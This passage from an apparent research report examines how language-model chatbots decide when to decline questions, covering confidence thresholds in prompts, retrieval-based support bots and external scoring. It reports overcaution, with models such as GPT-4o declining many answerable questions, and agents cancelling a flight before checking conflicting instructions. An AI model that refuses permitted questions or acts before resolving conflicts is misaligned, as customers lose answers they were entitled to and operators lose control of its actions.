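The last column shows the scores when Wang and colleagues had software decide which of the models' original answers to keep, by comparing the stated confidence with the correct cut-off for each penalty. All ten models improved but still scored below zero, so never answering would have scored higher at these penalties. On the easier GPQA questions, averaged over all the penalties, the same procedure brought smaller gains, from 0.02 for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.16 for Gemma 3n.

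Wang and colleagues conclude that models lack the "strategic agency" to act on their own doubts, but their prompt allows a more ordinary explanation. Right after the scoring rule it says "Provide your best answer in your own words", which a model could easily take as an order to answer. The researchers also tried a version that told the model to use its confidence to decide, and to reply "ABSTAIN" if it was not confident enough, but this changed very little. That version still included the request for a best answer, which conflicted with the instruction to abstain, so the experiment cannot show how much the request contributed to the result.

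### Naming the reply against raising the number

Moon varied the wording and the number separately, which none of the other three studies did systematically. The main models, 12 versions of four open model families with 3 to 8 billion parameters, answered 500 short factual questions, half from a trivia set and half from PopQA. Moon used Kalai and colleagues' note both unchanged and with the line that limits the reply to an answer or "I abstain".

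| Model | No rule | Told 50% | Told 90% | No rule, with line | Told 50%, with line | Told 90%, with line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 | 4% | 24% | 19% | 54% | 93% | 92% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 12% | 80% | 68% | 58% | 97% | 98% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 2% | 8% | 3% | 23% | 82% | 78% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7% | 19% | 19% | 42% | 63% | 66% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 6% | 17% | 14% | 18% | 38% | 41% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 6% | 40% | 37% | 90% | 97% | 98% |

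At a threshold of 75%, the added line raised the average share of questions that the 12 models declined from 20% to 91%. With the line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered that average by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the same change lowered it by 5.5 points, although a model following the instruction would decline more questions at a higher threshold.

A lack of room to decline more questions can't fully explain why the models' refusal rates changed so little between the 50% and 90% thresholds. A model that already declines 93% of the questions at 50% can't decline many more at 90%, but Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 had plenty of room and their rates changed by only about three points. Without the line, all the models had room.

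The "I abstain" line tells the model how to decline and forbids anything longer than an answer. Moon tested these parts separately at a threshold of 75%. Asking only for a short reply lowered abstention to 9%, so brevity did not cause the increase. A line that permitted abstaining but set no threshold raised it to 55%. Two paraphrases of the rule with the same meaning produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%. Rephrasing the rule made more difference than raising the threshold from 50% to 90%.

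Individual decisions were inconsistent too. Moon asked the questions at five thresholds from 50% to 99% and checked for reversals, in which a model declined at a lower threshold but answered at a higher one. Reversals occurred on 13.5% of the questions on average, and on 40% for one model. Most of them came from OLMo 3. When Moon counted only replies that declined in their first sentence as refusals, the reversal rate was between 32% and 54% for the three OLMo 3 versions and at most 2.3% for any other model. Reversals became rare with the "I abstain" line.

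That last result could mean that the models are following the rule, since a model that puts nearly every answer below 50% should decline nearly everything at every threshold. The released version of OLMo 3 would have to give estimates that low for 483 of the 500 questions, although its answers to them were right 32% of the time. This is hard to reconcile with the confidence it states when asked, which Moon describes as close to the top of the scale. Either its decisions rest on some other, much lower estimate, or they do not rest on an estimate at all. The second seems more likely, given how much a single line of wording could change them, but this is an inference.

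### Giving the model the probability

Moon then removed the need for the model to estimate its own certainty. For 50 questions, Moon showed the model its earlier answer in the prompt, stated the probability that this answer was correct, gave the threshold rule and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. The model only had to compare the probability with the threshold. With a stated probability of 70%, it should give the answer at a threshold of 50% and withhold it at 90%.

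Moon summarised the results in a score that is 1 for a model that follows the rule exactly and 0 for one that ignores the threshold. The score is the drop in a model's tendency to answer when the threshold rises from 50% to 90%, measured where the two thresholds call for different decisions (probabilities of 60%, 70%, 80% and 85%), minus any drop where they call for the same decision. The 12 models averaged 0.037. The score somewhat penalises gradual behaviour, but even a model with its cut-offs in the right places and a soft transition around them might score 0.22, far above that average.

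Two of the families, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, gave about as much weight to their own judgment of the answer as to the supplied probability, so the test does not fully isolate how they compare numbers. OLMo 3 relied almost entirely on the supplied probability but still barely applied the threshold.

The models did better when Moon removed the question and answer and gave them only the numbers. The average rose to 0.18, and the Tulu 3 versions rose from 0.03–0.05 to 0.30–0.51. The models can evidently make the comparison to some extent, but they fail to make it when given a real answer. A chatbot's customers always ask real questions, so the weaker result is the relevant one.

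Doing well on the probe did not carry over to ordinary questions either. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 0.31 on a smaller set of 20 questions, but their abstention moved by only about three points in the table above.

According to Moon, a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in frontier models, which refused more multiple-choice questions as the stated penalty for wrong answers grew, but still too rarely to maximize their scores. The models made better decisions about whether to answer when the researchers posed that decision by itself, or split the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score.

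### Why the results differ

| Study | Models | Questions | What the prompt states | Request for confidence | Effect of a higher level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai and colleagues | Four frontier models | Recall | Threshold and reward | None | More abstention, with one exception |
| Kumaran and colleagues | GPT-4o and three large open models | Recall, multiple choice | Threshold | Silent, before deciding | More abstention |
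| Wang and colleagues | Ten models of all sizes | Mostly reasoning | Penalty only | In the reply | Almost none |
| Moon | Open models, 3 to 32 billion parameters | Recall | Threshold and reward | None | Almost none, sometimes less abstention |

The studies differ in several ways at once, and nobody has tested the same models under all the combinations, so any explanation of why their results disagree is an inference from comparing the studies.

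Model size probably explains why Moon's results differ from those of Kalai and colleagues, since both used nearly the same note on questions of the same kind. Moon also ran four of the small models on a revised version of SimpleQA. Both they and the frontier models scored below zero at the 75% and 90% thresholds, but only the frontier models detectably abstained more at 90% than at 75%. In three model families, the larger member did better on the probe. Size can't explain the results of Wang and colleagues, however, because DeepSeek-V3.2 did not respond to the penalties in their test, while an earlier version of the same very large model responded to thresholds in the test by Kumaran and colleagues.

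The type of question might explain the difference. The models that responded to the instructions were recalling facts, while those that Wang and colleagues tested mostly had to reason. A model may be less likely to abstain after working through a long problem, and training models to reason did lower abstention on AbstentionBench. But DeepSeek-V3.2 did not respond to the penalties with or without its reasoning mode, and Moon's models did not respond to the threshold even on plain recall. Whether reasoning questions prevent models from responding to such instructions remains untested.

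Stating the rule as a penalty rather than a reward seems to make little difference. Kalai and colleagues tried penalties on a small scale and found similar performance. In Moon's test, the abstention rate at the 75% threshold was 24% with penalties and 20% with rewards. The frontier models in Wu and colleagues' study did respond to penalties.

A better explanation may be whether the prompt states the threshold. Kalai and colleagues told the model the percentage, as did Kumaran and colleagues. Even when Kalai and colleagues describe penalties in words, their example includes the resulting threshold ("hence abstain if <50% likely to be correct"). Wang and colleagues never gave it, so a model that read "−10 for an incorrect answer" had to work out the 91% threshold before applying it. The points scheme in I-CALM also left GPT-5 mini to work out the threshold, and the model hardly reacted when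 the penalty went from 1 to 100. The study by Wu and colleagues counts somewhat against this explanation if its prompts stated only penalties, though its models chose best when they had help calculating the threshold.

Asking for a confidence score may also have lowered abstention in the test by Wang and colleagues, as it did for GPT-5 mini in the I-CALM experiments. Kumaran and colleagues had the model silently estimate its confidence before deciding whether to answer, so declining was its only way to express doubt. The order may matter as much as the request, but no study has compared their effects on the same questions.

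The results suggest that large models respond to an explicit percentage, with a bias that varies by model, but often fail to adjust properly when given only a penalty for wrong answers. Small open models respond to little besides the mention of abstaining. The newest models in the four studies are Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. None of the studies covers their successors, the Gemini 4 and Claude Fable models, which differ widely from each other in how readily they decline to answer.

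For a company that wants a threshold in its system prompt, "answer only if you are more than 75% sure" is therefore a safer instruction than "a wrong answer costs three times what a right one earns". But the company can't tell from the percentage alone how often its chatbot will decline to answer. At a stated 75%, the models Moon tested declined between 4% and 98% of the same 500 questions, depending on the model and on whether the prompt specified the reply "I abstain". A company can test its own threshold by running the same customer questions with the percentage set to 50%, set to 90% and deleted. If the chatbot declines much the same questions each time, the percentage has no effect, and any caution it shows comes from the rest of the sentence.

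## Do refusal instructions work when the chatbot answers from company documents?

In tests of stated confidence thresholds, models mostly had to answer from memory, without documents. A customer-service chatbot usually answers from company documents, so the model has to judge whether those documents contain the answer. Refusal instructions can work well when the documents plainly lack the answer. They work much less well when the search returns text that is close to the answer but doesn't contain it, and they offer little protection against errors in the documents themselves.

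### How retrieval works

Before any customer asks a question, retrieval software splits the company's pages into short passages and computes an embedding for each, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. When a question arrives, the software computes its embedding and looks for the passages with the closest embeddings. Many systems combine this with a keyword search, and some use a second model to reorder the results by relevance. The software then puts the top few passages into the prompt with the question and the operator's instructions, and the model writes the answer.

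In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) built a system of this kind from 2,642 wiki pages. It split the pages into 11,612 passages of about 1,500 characters and retrieved five per question. For 9% of the questions answerable from the wiki, those five did not include the passage the question came from.

A search by meaning returns its closest passages for every question, however poor the match, so it doesn't signal when it has found nothing useful. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, contrast this with a web cache, which reports a miss when it lacks the requested page. Operators therefore rely on instructions in the prompt, typically to answer only from the supplied text and to decline if the answer isn't there.

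### A wrong answer with a real source

Suppose a customer asks an electronics shop's chatbot, "I bought headphones in your outlet sale three weeks ago and haven't opened them. Can I get a refund?" The general returns page offers a full refund on unopened items within 30 days. A separate page limits outlet purchases to an exchange within 14 days. The search ranks the general page first because it mentions refunds and unopened items, and the outlet page isn't in the top five results. The chatbot replies that the customer has nine days left to claim a full refund, and links to the returns page.

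The prompt gives the model no reason to decline, because the headphones are unopened, the purchase is less than 30 days old, and the answer follows from the page. The answer includes a genuine link, but its promise is false. The model would probably state high confidence in it, and software that compares the draft with its source, such as AWS's grounding check, would probably approve it.

Adding a sentence such as "Outlet purchases have separate terms" to the returns page would show that the page doesn't cover those purchases, so the refusal instruction could work, but other kinds of failure need different remedies.

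| Failure | Example | Can a refusal instruction catch it? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No page has the answer | The shop never published its outlet terms | Often | Writing the page |
| The search misses the right page | The outlet page ranks seventh | Only if the retrieved passages look incomplete | Better search, links between pages |
| Two pages conflict | One page gives 30 days, another 14 | Sometimes, if the search finds both | Removing one of them |
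| The page is out of date | The 30-day rule ended last month | Rarely | Updating the page |
| The question has a false premise | A customer asks about the fee for a service the shop doesn't offer | Sometimes | A complete list of services |
| The model misreads a correct page | It counts the 30 days from the wrong date | Rarely | Checking the draft, calculating dates with a tool |

### When the text lacks the answer

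*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a text sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question. The answer need not be true, so an outdated returns page can be sufficient. Incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory text is insufficient. Using this definition, human annotators judged the text sufficient for 63 of 115 deliberately difficult questions and insufficient for the other 52. Five models then answered the questions.

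| Model | Wrong, sufficient text | Declined, sufficient text | Wrong, insufficient text | Declined, insufficient text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 1.6% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 4.8% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 11.1% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 4.8% | 19.2% | 73.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 3.2% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

The samples are small (GPT-4o's 15.4% represents eight questions), and the models date from 2024. The study's standard prompt told the models to use only the search results and to end every reply with "The answer is:", but it did not mention declining to answer. The results therefore show how the models behaved without a refusal instruction.

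Joren and colleagues also found that models declined to answer less often when given documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. They suggest that any supporting text may raise a model's confidence, even if it lacks the answer. But these rates include questions that the documents answer, so an operator would want part of this drop.

Thakur and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring abstention only on questions that the documents could not answer. They froze a copy of the wiki for the video game Minecraft in March 2025 and wrote 300 questions about features that appeared on the wiki later, plus 700 questions that the frozen copy did answer. They instructed each model to abstain explicitly when it lacked the answer. Across 27 models, some tested both with and without extended reasoning, the average rate of correct abstention rose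 from 17.1% without documents to 56.4% with five retrieved passages. Accuracy on the answerable questions also rose, from 24.3% to 68.5%.

Results varied widely between models. With retrieval, Gemma 4 31B correctly abstained on 83.3% of the unanswerable questions and Qwen3-Next on 13.0%. Neither model size nor release date was significantly associated with this rate. Background detail in the questions made correct abstention less likely. Each question opened with a short scenario, such as a player riding a horse across the plains, which tended to bring up related but useless passages. Removing the scenarios raised correct abstention from 50.9% to 57.4% in the ten models tested. Customers also often describe their situation first, so a test with short, bare questions may overstate how often a support chatbot declines to answer.

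Two other studies from 2026 instructed small open models to refuse and got opposite results. Setiawan, in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. They answered at most 1% of questions when none of the passages contained the answer. Chen and colleagues told 12 models with up to 32 billion parameters to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered 40.0% to 99.3% of such questions.

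The most likely explanation is that the passages in one study came closer to an answer than those in the other. Setiawan removed every passage that contained the answer or a step towards it, while Chen and colleagues often left part of the evidence in place. In one of their examples, the question is when the director of the film *Parasite* was born, and the remaining passages give the director's name but not the year of birth. The reply format may also have contributed, since Setiawan's software made every reply begin with a choice between "answer" and "abstain". Even without the explicit instruction, the models in Setiawan's study answered less than 4% of the questions in five of the six combinations of model and question set.

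A company that tests its chatbot with questions unrelated to its documents will therefore get misleadingly good results. Such questions are easy to spot. Chen and colleagues show that a program that only counts the words a question shares with the passage can tell answerable questions from unrelated ones with hardly any errors, scoring 0.993 where 0.5 is chance. Its score fell to 0.573 when the unanswerable questions were ones people had written about the same passage.

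### Documents with deliberate defects

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of defects. It started with 100 questions that all the frontier models in the study had answered correctly from a supplied passage. Language models then used 176 kinds of edit to introduce one of six problems into the question or passage: ambiguity, contradiction, missing information, a false premise, the wrong level of detail, or a request for an opinion that facts cannot settle. The mildest edits left the question answerable, and the stronger ones called for a refusal. This produced 1,600 test cases. A second set of 1,506 cases gave the model ten passages at a time, on subjects including business, finance and law.

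The main measure, refusal accuracy, counts a refusal only if the model also names the right reason. Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest with one passage, at 73.0%, but fell to 36.1% with ten, where DeepSeek-R1 led with 47.4%. Refusals would protect customers better than these figures suggest, because a chatbot that declines for the wrong reason still avoids giving a false answer.

The plain refusal rates show the trade-off more directly. With one passage, GPT-4o declined at least 88% of the unanswerable questions, but also 62.8% of the answerable ones. OpenAI's o4-mini declined only 17.8% of the answerable questions, but answered 21.5% of the unanswerable ones. The Claude models answered about 11% of the unanswerable questions and declined 32% to 42% of the answerable ones. With ten passages, Amazon's Nova Premier answered more than half of the unanswerable questions. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason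 for longer improved its refusal accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Results varied widely by type of defect. On the single-passage set, models correctly identified missing information in 76% to 98% of cases, while the best model recognised a mismatch in the level of detail in only 31.1%. The scoring exaggerates this gap, because models tended to give "missing information" as their reason whatever the problem was. The weak result still matters for a company, because using a general returns page to answer a specific question about outlet goods involves a similar mismatch.

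### Outdated and conflicting pages

Setiawan also tested passages that contained a wrong answer. Software replaced the correct name, date or number in one passage with a false one of the same kind, then put it among four passages without an answer. With the refusal instruction, the models answered 41.6% of these questions, down from 58.2% without it. Of the answers they gave, 63% repeated the planted error and 3% were correct. Telling the models to reason about the evidence first lowered the share answered slightly, to 37.8%.

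The models in this test were mostly doing what the prompt asked, though Setiawan counts every answer as a failure. The prompt told them to abstain if the text didn't contain enough information, and the text appeared to contain the answer. An employee who saw only those five passages would probably make the same mistake. Clumsy edits may have caused some of the abstentions, since 13% of the replacements in a checked sample did not fit their sentence. A returns page that has merely gone out of date has no such edits, so a chatbot might repeat an outdated rule more often than these models repeated a planted answer.

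If the search returns two pages that conflict, the model might detect the conflict, but it often fails to, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in the tests by Madhusudhan and colleagues.

Conflicts are more serious when the chatbot can also take actions. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on pairs of tasks that differed in one detail, so that the model should complete one task and stop at the other. In one task, a file lists its approved version as 2024, but the official register lists 2025. Across eight kinds of problem, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks in a pair correctly 59.5% of the time. Some models noticed the problem only after acting, for example by cancelling a flight before finding that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. A support chatbot that can cancel orders could fail in the same way.

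The reliable remedy for outdated pages is to remove or correct them. Search that favours recent pages, as GOV.UK Chat's does, helps when the collection contains both the old and new versions, but not when nobody has published a new one.

### Questions about things the documents don't mention

One of the Minecraft questions asks how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The correct answer is 4, but the retrieved passages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond armour because copper was added later. Gemma 4 31B replied that the context did not contain the answer, while Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armour was "not a recognized item" and would therefore provide 0 points.

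Thakur and colleagues call the second reply a premise denial. With retrieval, such denials made up 13.8% of all replies to the unanswerable questions, down from 32.4% without it. A support chatbot makes this error when it tells a customer that a plan launched yesterday doesn't exist, and the opposite error when it names a fee for a plan the company has never sold. If the documents don't mention a plan, the model cannot distinguish a new plan from one that never existed, unless one of the documents gives a complete list of plans.

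An operator can ask the chatbot to say that it can't find the plan, not that the plan doesn't exist. That reply is accurate whether or not the plan exists. Thakur and colleagues did not test whether a warning about newer items would reduce premise denials, so its effect is unknown.

### Correct pages, misread

Even when the text was sufficient, the five models Joren and colleagues tested answered between 3.2% and 25.4% of the questions wrongly. In some cases, the reference answer disagreed with the source, so the model may not have been at fault. In others, the model failed to combine several facts or made an arithmetic mistake.

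A refusal instruction is unlikely to prevent errors in which the model finds the right page but draws the wrong conclusion from it, because the instruction applies when the model finds no answer. The operator can move some of the work out of the model, for example by having an ordinary program calculate the last day for a return.

### Declining when the answer is there

The opposite error is to decline although the retrieved text contains the answer. Its frequency varies enormously between studies.

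| Study | Models | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| Joren and colleagues | Five models from 2024 | 1.6–11.1% |
| Thakur and colleagues | 27 models, mostly from 2025 and 2026 | 2.7% on average, 21.3% at most |
| Chen and colleagues | 12 open models | 0.3–29.7% |
| Muhamed and colleagues | Frontier models, mildly altered text | 17.8–62.8% |

Differences between the prompts probably explain much of the spread. Thakur and colleagues let their models use their own knowledge as well as the documents, while Muhamed and colleagues restricted theirs to the supplied text and gave them a list of refusal codes. When Thakur and colleagues tried the RefusalBench prompt on their own questions, the models declined many answerable ones. The mild edits in RefusalBench also made its answerable questions harder than ordinary ones, and about 7% to 12% of its test cases failed a human check.

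*LIT-RAGBench* (2026), which covers Japanese and English, found that over-abstention also varies widely between models. The rate was 12% for Qwen3-235B, one of the larger open models, and smaller models such as Llama 3.1 8B tended to decline more often. In pilot runs for *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), one third of a commercial product's failures were abstentions on questions that the retrieved text did answer, which a company would miss if it counted only false answers.

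In Setiawan's data, a refusal instruction led three models to withhold 378 answers across 1,000 questions that came with correct supporting passages. About 205 of these answers would have been wrong and 173 correct. By the threshold formula, the instruction was worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least 0.84 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. Most companies would accept that assumption for questions about refunds.

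The share of abstentions that are mistaken also depends on how rare unanswerable questions are. Gemma 4 31B had one of the best combined results in the Minecraft test, declining 83.3% of the unanswerable questions and only 4.3% of the answerable ones. If 5% of the questions put to a company's chatbot were unanswerable, a model with the same rates would correctly decline about 42 of every 1,000 questions and wrongly decline about 41. Some of those 41 refusals would be reasonable given the passages the model received, because the search had failed to supply the right one.

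A model that relies on the documents can also decline questions it could have answered from memory. *MuninAI* (2026) tested a system for research groups and found that adding a fixed set of five search results raised the abstention rate of the model Qwen3.6 from 22.6% to 74.9%, and its score fell below what it achieved without documents. When the search missed the relevant paper, the model treated the information as unavailable. Declining is right for questions about a company's own refund terms, since the model has no reliable memory of them. For general questions, such as how to reset a common type of router, the operator might prefer an answer from memory.

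Some replies fall between answering and declining, such as "I can't find this in our policies, but you usually have 30 days." *MARO* (2026), which tests question answering over Korean policy reports, counts these hedged replies separately. A company should do the same, because counting this reply as a refusal would hide the fact that the customer was given a deadline that may be false.

### Checking the evidence before the model answers

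An operator can also have a separate program judge whether the passages are sufficient before the chatbot drafts an answer. Joren and colleagues gave this task to Gemini 1.5 Pro, with instructions and one worked example. Its judgments matched the human labels on 93% of the 115 questions, compared with 88% for a smaller model.

They advise against declining every time this check fails, because models correctly answered 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient text, partly from memory and partly by guessing well. Instead, they combined the check with the model's stated confidence to predict which answers would be wrong. Compared with using confidence alone, this raised Gemma 2 27B's accuracy on answered questions by more than 10% on one question set when the same share of questions was answered, but brought no improvement on another. Their objection to a strict rule is weaker for company policies,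 where a lucky guess is less likely and a wrong one may cost the customer money.

Chen and colleagues built a much smaller checker, RINSE, which takes about 37 milliseconds per question. It adds up three scores: whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any of them offers an answer, and whether a small language model that reads them together treats them as sufficient. In pairs of one sufficient and one insufficient case, RINSE gave the sufficient case the higher score 83.7% of the time, compared with 78.4% for a frontier model and 74.6% for the best of ten earlier methods. On its worst question set, RINSE's figure fell to 68.4%. RINSE is accurate enough to decide when to search again or ask the customer a question. A company that used it to block answers would have to choose a cut-off by testing it on its own questions, and would still block a substantial number of answers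 that the passages support and allow a substantial number that they don't.

Letting the chatbot judge the evidence itself and search again can make it worse at declining questions the documents don't answer. When Thakur and colleagues allowed up to two more rounds of search, correct abstention fell from 56.4% to 46.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions rose by less than one point. Extra searches bring in more near misses that the model can mistake for the answer. One model first declined a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, then found a passage about Magma Cubes and answered from that. More text may be part of the problem, because retrieving ten passages at once instead of five also lowered correct abstention, from 56.8% to 51.7% in the 11 models tested.

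None of these checks can confirm that a page is true or that it applies to the customer. Setiawan tried to catch false pages by comparing the model's answer from the documents with its answer from memory, and declining to answer if they disagreed. This cut the share of misleading questions answered from 41.6% to 13.3%, but it also withheld half of the answers that the models had got right with good documents. The comparison made almost no difference in one case where the model usually had no answer from memory. A chatbot answering questions about one shop's outlet terms would usually have no answer from memory either.

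## Do thresholds outside the prompt, or training, work better?

With an external threshold, software scores each of the model's draft answers and shows it only if the score clears a cut-off. Raising the cut-off can therefore never produce more answers, whereas raising the percentage in a prompt sometimes did. The method works reasonably well if the company has a set of graded answers to questions like those its customers ask. Without them, it can do worse than a chatbot that never answers. Training can also teach a model to abstain, but most of the controlled experiments use small models, and the trained caution can disappear when the prompt changes.

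### From draft to decision

Suppose a phone company wants its chatbot to give only answers that are at least 75% likely to be right. With the procedure Moon tested, the chatbot would handle each question in four steps.

1. The model drafts an answer, under an instruction never to abstain.
2. The software asks the model in a new prompt whether the draft is correct and takes P(True) as the score.
3. The software converts this score into a success rate, using earlier drafts that staff have graded.
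4. If the success rate is above 75%, the customer sees the draft. Otherwise, the customer sees a prepared message.

The third step is recalibration. Moon used isotonic regression, which fits a step function to the graded drafts, so the estimated success rate can stay level or rise with the score, but never fall. If graded drafts with scores between 0.90 and 0.95 were right 60% of the time, a new draft with a score of 0.93 counts as 60% likely to be right, and the software withholds it. Recalibration corrects overconfidence, but it can't help if wrong answers score as high as right ones.

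A confidence cut-off performs much worse without recalibration. For the released version of OLMo 3, a 75% cut-off on the raw score averaged −0.89 points per question when each wrong answer lost three points. Recalibrating on 100 graded drafts raised the average to −0.04, on 200 to +0.02 and on all 2,540 to +0.04. The first 200 grades gave almost all of the benefit, and a support team could produce that many.

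### What the external threshold gained

Moon compared the external threshold with the prompt that states the threshold and allows only an answer or "I abstain". The table gives averages for the same 12 small open models on the same 500 factual questions.

| Threshold | Answered, external | Accuracy, external | Answered, in the prompt | Accuracy, in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 71% | 7% | 82% |
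| 75% | 17% | 82% | 9% | 84% |
| 90% | 4% | 89% | 8% | 81% |

As the external threshold rose, the models answered fewer questions and got a larger share of them right. Raising the number in the prompt did not have this effect. At 50%, the external threshold scored higher than the prompt threshold for all 12 models, but at 75% the difference was too small to tell from chance.

The gain at 50% seems to come from answering more questions, because P(True) was not clearly better than the prompt for selecting which ones to answer. When Moon used P(True) to select as many answers as the prompt had allowed, accuracy was only two to four points higher, which could be chance.

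The external threshold withheld many correct answers. Out of every 100 questions, the models got about 47 right when they had to answer everything. The 75% cut-off let through about 14 correct answers and 3 false ones. A perfect selector would have shown only the 47 correct answers. The external threshold achieved 39% of the gain in score possible with perfect selection at the 50% cut-off, 10% at 75% and 2% at 90%.

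At the 75% level, seven of eight other open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, scored higher with the external threshold than with the prompt. Wang and colleagues similarly found that all ten of their models scored higher when software applied the correct cut-off to the models' stated confidence.

All the figures in the table depend on graded drafts from the same pool of questions. Moon also recalibrated on general trivia and applied the result to PopQA, where many questions concern obscure subjects. At the 75% cut-off, the software showed 29% of the drafts and scored worse than if it had never answered. The average score implies that only about half of the drafts shown were right. The ranking of the drafts had not changed, but the cut-off was now too lenient, because a confidence score that meant a fairly safe answer on trivia meant an answer that was right only about half the time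 on obscure subjects. When the software was recalibrated on PopQA and applied to trivia, the cut-off was too strict, and the software showed 11% of the drafts and scored slightly above zero.

A phone company could make the same mistake by grading answers about its established tariffs and then launching a new tariff. The scores would not show that answers rated at 75% confidence were no longer correct 75% of the time. The company would have to keep grading a sample of recent answers to notice.

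### Comparing two answers

An operator who can't access the probabilities required for P(True) can still ask the model the same question twice. Kalai and colleagues ran a consistency check of this kind on four frontier models. If the model judges that its two answers agree, the check returns the first one. Otherwise, it returns "I don't know."

| Model | Correct, without and with check | Wrong, without and with check | Net score, plain question | Told 50% | With check | Both |
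|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% | 43 | 46 | 52 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% | 5 | 18 | 28 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% | 2 | 22 | 21 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% | 7 | 14 | 14 | 17 |

On SimpleQA, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 0.71 to 0.61, but its net score, which subtracts a point for each wrong answer, rose from 0.43 to 0.52. Per 100 questions, it gave 10 fewer correct answers and about 19 fewer wrong ones. GPT-5 gave 7 fewer correct answers and about 30 fewer wrong ones. The wrong-answer figures are calculated from rounded scores.

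The check did at least as well as the 50% note for three of the models and almost as well for Grok 4, and the two together did best for all four. The check could matter more at stricter thresholds. If a wrong answer loses three points, Gemini 3 Pro would score about +34 per 100 questions with the check alone, while it scored −5 with the 75% note alone. But by the same calculation, Claude Opus 4.5 would score about −26 with the check alone, slightly worse than with the note.

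Some arithmetic explains both the benefit and the loss. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability p, and various false answers with probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on. If the two attempts are independent and the model judges their agreement correctly, then

chance of showing the right answer = p²

chance of showing a false answer = q₁² + q₂² + …

A model might answer a question correctly 70% of the time and give each of three false answers 10% of the time. Accepting an answer only if the model gives it twice cuts the chance of a false answer from 30% to 3%, but it also cuts the chance of a right one from 70% to 49%. The check rejects almost all guesses that are spread over many possible answers. A model that picks a birthday at random from 365 dates gives the same wrong date twice about 0.3% of the time.

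Comparing two answers doesn't catch errors that the chatbot repeats. A chatbot that gives the same wrong return period 90% of the time will give it in both answers 81% of the time.

Hintsanen observed this failure in a gate that combines three signals: agreement among three answers, stability when the question is rephrased, and the share of the answer's words that also appear in the supplied text. The gate blocks an answer when the average of the three is below 0.45. On ten questions whose two sources contradicted each other, it let through seven answers from each of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Each model had picked one source and kept to it, so its answers to a question agreed with each other and with part of the text.

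The refusal instruction in the same study stopped both models from answering any of these ten questions, but unlike the gate, it also made each model decline an answerable one. Hintsanen recommends using both, but with the instruction in place, the gate only reduced GPT-3.5-turbo's hallucinations from three to two in the 50-item test. It helped more on the 100 questions without supporting text. GPT-3.5-turbo had answered 38 of them despite the instruction. With the gate, it answered none, though some of the lost answers may have been true.

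### Semantic entropy

Agreement records how many answers match the main one and ignores how the rest are spread. Semantic entropy takes the spread into account. The software samples several answers, groups them by meaning, so that "£40" and "forty pounds" count as one, and calculates

entropy = −Σ p_c ln p_c,

where p_c is the share of answers in group c. If all ten answers mean the same, the entropy is zero. If seven give a fee as £40 and three give it as £35, it is 0.61. If the three dissenting answers each name a different fee, it rises to 0.94, although agreement is 70% in both cases. The operator then sets a maximum entropy in place of a minimum agreement.

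*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) compared such scores on open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. On two sets of factual questions, agreement had an AUROC of 0.81 and 0.82, where 0.5 is chance, while semantic entropy had 0.52 and 0.55. The test was hardly fair to semantic entropy, because the software grouped two answers together only if their wording matched exactly. Even a good implementation shares the weakness of the two-answer check, since ten repetitions of the same error also have an entropy of zero.

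### Cost and delay

P(True) adds one short model call per draft, or two in Moon's version, which repeats the question with the options reversed. The two-answer check adds a second full draft and a judging call. Measuring agreement or semantic entropy over ten samples takes nine drafts beyond the first.

Kalai and colleagues spent $2,778.56 on their experiment with the four models, largely because the models reasoned at length before answering. The experiment used 4,326 questions and five versions of the prompt, so the cost was about three cents each time a model handled a question, including grading. At that rate, a support chatbot that receives 100,000 questions a month would cost about $3,200 a month to run, and less with a cheaper model or shorter reasoning.

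The software can request several drafts at once, so the delay is roughly the time taken by the slowest draft plus the judging call. But the customer must wait for the check to finish, while an ordinary chatbot can display its answer as the model writes it.

### What conformal methods guarantee

An operator who sets a 75% cut-off still doesn't know what share of the displayed answers will be false. With conformal methods, the operator chooses a maximum error rate, and the software uses drafts graded for correctness to find a cut-off that keeps errors within that limit. According to *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026), Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues built such a method for language models, which scores how similar sampled answers are and bounds the hallucination rate. Mohri and Hashimoto applied the idea to single claims, so the software removes the doubtful parts of an answer and keeps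 the rest.

In Kotte's version, the software begins with the strictest cut-off and works downwards. At each one, it takes the n graded drafts that would be shown and calculates

upper bound = observed error rate + √(ln(2/δ) / 2n),

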